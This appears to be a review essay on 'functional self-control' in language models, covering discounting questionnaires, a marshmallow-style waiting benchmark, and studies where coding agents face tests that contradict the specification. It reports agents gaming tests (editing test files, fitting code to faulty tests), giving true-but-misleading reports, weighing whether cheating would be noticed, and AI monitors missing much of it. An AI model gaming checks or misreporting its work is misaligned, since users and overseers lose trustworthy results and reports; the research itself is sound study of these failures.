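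The intervention worked best several layers before the layer where the preference was easiest to read. As in brain research, changing activity is a better test of cause than reading it. But this experiment covers only one small model and one kind of financial choice, and the added activity may have made the model's writing sound more focused on the long term without changing how it valued delay.

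Telling a model to be patient doesn't always work. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 older models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and told them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to think of the future, and others gave the same answer every time. The two responsive models also chose patiently when told to answer as an AI. Since they chose impatiently when told to be present-oriented, this may reflect how they expect an AI to behave more than any settled preference of their own.

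Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested seven newer models: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3. Each model answered the Kirby questionnaire 30 times in each of five conditions. All started out patient, with median k values between 0.0003 and 0.006. Telling a model at the start of a conversation that it was under pressure raised k 2.8-fold on average, although three of the seven showed no change. When the same words came after the model had answered once, k rose 12.6-fold.

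A model with k at 0.001 values $100 due in 100 days at $91. A 2.8-fold rise in k reduces that to $78, and a 12.6-fold rise reduces it to $44. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. That seems likely, because the first answers in those conversations were much like those in fresh conversations. A description of repeated failure and criticism that didn't use the word "pressure" raised k only 1.4-fold, and the effect disappeared when Ozer and Nti excluded questionnaires on which a model had given the same letter throughout.

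The models received no money in any of these studies. The Kirby questionnaire also can't detect a preference reversal, because its smaller sum is always available today. A model with a low k might still change its ranking of two rewards as both got closer in time.

### Waiting one step at a time

An agent that is waiting for something has to choose repeatedly, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire makes each choice once. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted Mischel's marshmallow experiment to test repeated choice. At each step, their program sent Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a message that another minute had passed, and the model replied that it would wait or eat the marshmallow. An agent that waited about 20 minutes got two marshmallows.

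The model gave in on 24 per cent of 19,200 runs, and about half of those lapses came at the first step. After that, the risk of giving in averaged less than 1 per cent a step, whereas one might expect it to rise if resisting used up a resource. The fall doesn't show that resisting got easier for any one agent, because the agents most likely to give in had already done so.

Much of the giving in came from the roles Manakina and colleagues assigned. They told most agents to play a child, an adult or an older person, with a stronger or weaker liking for sweets. At any given step, the odds of giving in were 66 times higher for a child than for an adult, and about 30 times higher for an agent with a craving than for one with a neutral attitude. When the researchers removed age and craving from the instructions, nearly every agent waited until the end. A model told to play a child who craves sweets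 is arguably following instructions when it eats the marshmallow, so many of these lapses may be accurate role-play.

The researchers also required some agents to ask themselves a question before each decision and let others choose whether to do so. The requirement raised the odds of giving in at each step by 42 per cent, and the share of agents that eventually gave in from 22 to 26 per cent. Manakina and colleagues suggest that deliberating early may focus attention on the temptation. This resembles the finding that children gave up sooner when they thought about the treats.

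The same team's wider study, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, covered eight models and 84,540 runs and found a much smaller effect, with forced self-questioning raising the odds by only 10 per cent. Seeing what other agents chose had raised the risk in the Gemini study but made no difference across the eight models. The two studies are not independent, because both included the same Gemini model, but together they suggest that such effects vary a lot between models.

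Agents gave in on about one run in six in the wider study, and their explanations varied with how long they had waited. Of those that gave in during the first six steps, 43 per cent mentioned an impulse or craving. In the last six steps, only 16 per cent did, while 20 per cent mentioned tiredness or the effort of waiting. The researchers doubt that this shift shows ego depletion, although the explanations suggest it if taken literally. They think it more likely that the models have learnt how people write about waiting, or that the task makes tiredness a natural excuse only after many steps.

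### Refusing a shortcut in words and taking it in practice

Ozer and Nti compared models' statements about shortcuts with their actions. They first gave each of seven models 200 written workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. Shortcuts included marking a failing test as skipped so that everything appeared to pass, and quietly using computing capacity reserved for another team.

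The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when they had to imagine human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for nearly all of these choices. When the models imagined human impulses, each added level of pressure raised the odds of a shortcut by 40 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the shortcut in all 200 of its dilemmas, and it gave moral reasons for 88 of the 100 refusals it made while imagining human impulses.

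In the second part, the models worked as agents on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification for a temperature converter gave the standard formula, but one test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or its program passed the faulty test.

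They registered the design and hypotheses for five of the models before collecting these 600 episodes. They added Gemini and Kimi afterwards, so their results are exploratory. The last two columns of the table are exploratory for every model.

| Model | Status of the cheating result | Cheated, out of 120 episodes | Explained the conflict clearly when cheating | Cheated after the added instruction, out of 40 |
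|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Registered | 0 | No cheating | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Registered | 0 | No cheating | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Registered | 103 (86%) | 19 of 103 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Registered | 83 (69%) | 30 of 83 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Registered | 78 (65%) | 23 of 78 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Exploratory | 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Exploratory | 83 (69%) | 70 of 83 | 0 |

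GPT-5.6 Sol never edited a test, but it changed its own program until the faulty test passed. It then typically reported that all five tests passed, which was true but misleading. The registered analysis confirmed a gap between how models answered the dilemmas and how they behaved in the programming tasks. A model that refuses every shortcut in conversation may therefore still take one in a programming task, although the dilemmas and the tasks differed in many ways besides whether the model had to act.

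Pressure seemed to increase cheating, and a warning that a human auditor would review every change seemed to reduce it, but neither registered effect was statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. Exploratory analyses suggest that the effects depended on the type of pressure and the model. Among the three registered models that cheated, a history of failure and criticism raised the rate from 68 to 86 per cent, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67 per cent. The auditor warning reduced cheating from 97 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95 to 43 per cent for Kimi, but made little or no difference to the others.

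The two models that never cheated are both versions of Claude, and Claude helped Ozer and Nti with their data-collection code and proofreading, so the results call for some caution. But they measured cheating from the agents' files, which required no judgement, and they released their code and transcripts so that others can check the results.

### An unsettled priority or weak resistance?

Ozer and Nti then ran another 280 episodes with all seven models, adding an instruction that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it. They told the agents to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict instead of changing their code to fit. No agent cheated. In comparable episodes without the instruction, five of the models had cheated 88 per cent of the time. Those five completed 200 of the new episodes without cheating, so their true rate with the instruction is probably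 below about 1.5 per cent on tasks like these.

The original instructions told agents to follow the specification and pass the tests, which they couldn't do together, and didn't say which came first. The Claude models put the specification first, and the others usually put the tests first. If the other five had also put the specification first but been too weak to stick to it, they should still have lapsed sometimes when the instructions stated that ranking, especially after repeated failure, but they never did. The auditor warning gave agents another reason not to cheat, yet DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often with it as without it.

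Steep discounting can't explain the cheating, because waiting would not have made the faulty test correct. Noise can't explain why Gemini cheated 120 times out of 120. Nor were the agents mistaken about the tests, since two AI judges agreed that in 97 per cent of cheating episodes the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict. Of the usual causes of taking an early reward, only the objective remains. These agents treated passing the tests as the goal because the instructions allowed it.

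But the agents weren't simply confused about what the user wanted. In about a third of cheating episodes, the agent called its own approach a hack or cheating in its reasoning, and in about a third it considered whether someone would notice. An agent that believed the tests came first would have had little reason to do either. Most agents also failed to explain the conflict clearly in their reports. Kimi cheated as often as Qwen but usually explained what it had done, so how often an agent breaks a specification doesn't determine how often it admits to it.

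### Harder tasks and older models

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, had already tested how instructions affect cheating, also using tests that contradict the specification. On short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose instruction. Under the strictest instruction, which was to stop, point out any flawed test and not write code just to pass it, the rate fell to 1 per cent. The same change cut the cheating rate of o3, another OpenAI model of 2025, from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

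The strict instruction worked much less well on repairs to real software, where an agent has to understand several files. GPT-5 still cheated 54 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent under looser wording. These are older models, and the rates may have changed since. Still, the result suggests that Ozer and Nti might not have ended cheating on larger tasks, because their 20 tasks were as simple as finding a median or recognising a leap year.

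Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let agents end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's rate of taking the shortcut on the real repairs fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A similar option may help explain Ozer and Nti's later result, because they also told their agents that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. Their added instruction, which they describe as one sentence but is actually two, combines a priority, a prohibition and permission to leave a test failing. The experiment can't show which of these produced the effect.

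Removing the shortcut also worked. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents did worse on ordinary versions of the tasks. AI monitors were less reliable. They detected 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the real repairs. In the earlier 100-step example, a monitor that blocked half of the attempts instead of 95 per cent would lower the agent's chance of never taking the shortcut from 95 to 61 per cent.

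More recent work suggests that the problem isn't limited to contradictory tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checked their programs with hidden tests that combined the same features. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence than passing an impossible test, because an honest attempt could also produce a program that fails when its features are combined.

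*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that attempted shortcuts were rare on easy problems and most common on the hardest ones, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. An agent that chooses by comparing values could behave this way without any loss of self-control. As the honest route looks less likely to succeed, the shortcut becomes more attractive, much as a child has less reason to wait once she doubts that the promised reward will come. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which agents cheated more on tasks that were easier before being altered for the study. But the alterations made every task impossible to solve honestly, and an agent may need to understand a difficult task quite well before it can fake a solution.

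### A weight, a rule or a plan

The four views of self-control would explain the added instruction differently. Suppose an agent values having its work accepted at 10 and following the specification at 6. Under the original instructions, cheating is worth 10 and an honest program 6, so the agent cheats. On the value-based view, the instruction could change this by doubling the weight on the specification, which makes the honest program worth 12, or by making an honest report count as accepted work too, which makes honesty worth 16. A rule would instead remove the shortcut from consideration, whatever it was worth.

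| What the addition does | Honest program | Cheating | Choice if acceptance is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 | Cheat |
| Doubles the weight on the specification | 12 | 10 | Cheat |
| Makes an honest report acceptable | 16 | 10 | Honest |
| Rules out cheating | 6 | Not considered | Honest |

All three changes lead to honesty at the original stakes, so the existing result can't separate them. Making acceptance more important would help distinguish them. If cheating returned gradually as the stakes rose, a greater weight on the specification would be the best explanation. If it didn't, researchers could remove the permission to report a conflict and test whether the priority and the prohibition were enough by themselves.

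Bratman's theory offers a related explanation. The addition settles in advance what to do if a conflict arises, so the agent can carry out a plan instead of working out a ranking after its tests have failed. Such a plan would work like the compatibility filter in his software architecture. But the agents in this experiment followed a plan that the user supplied, so the result doesn't show that they could have made and kept a resolution of their own.

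Ainslie's account fits less well. Nothing in the experiment made one episode a precedent for the next, so an agent had no later choices to protect. The instruction was also a requirement set by someone else rather than a personal rule.

A theorist who treats control as a separate process might compare the addition to the instructions in the Stroop task. The agents may have been able to hold back all along, but needed to know which response to support. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that something other than the agents' capacity for control had failed.

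### Why "temptation" describes behaviour here

Ozer and Nti use the term "functional self-control" for patterns of behaviour that match the human ones, whatever produces them. They don't claim that models feel temptation or stress. If an agent writes about craving a marshmallow, or about the risk of failing its evaluation, as a struggling person might, that isn't evidence that it feels a struggle, because it learnt from many texts like that.

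Even as a description of behaviour, "temptation" may be too strong, since it implies a change of preference. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every shortcut in the dilemmas but took one in most of the programming tasks. This may not be a change of preference, because the refusals came in separate conversations about different situations. They may only show what the model says when someone asks about shortcuts.

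To find out, researchers could describe the faulty test to an agent and ask what it will do, let it do the task, and then ask whether it stands by the result. An agent that said it would follow the specification, cheated when the test failed, and then disowned the program would have behaved as a tempted person does. An agent that said from the start that it would make every test pass would not have gone against an earlier preference.
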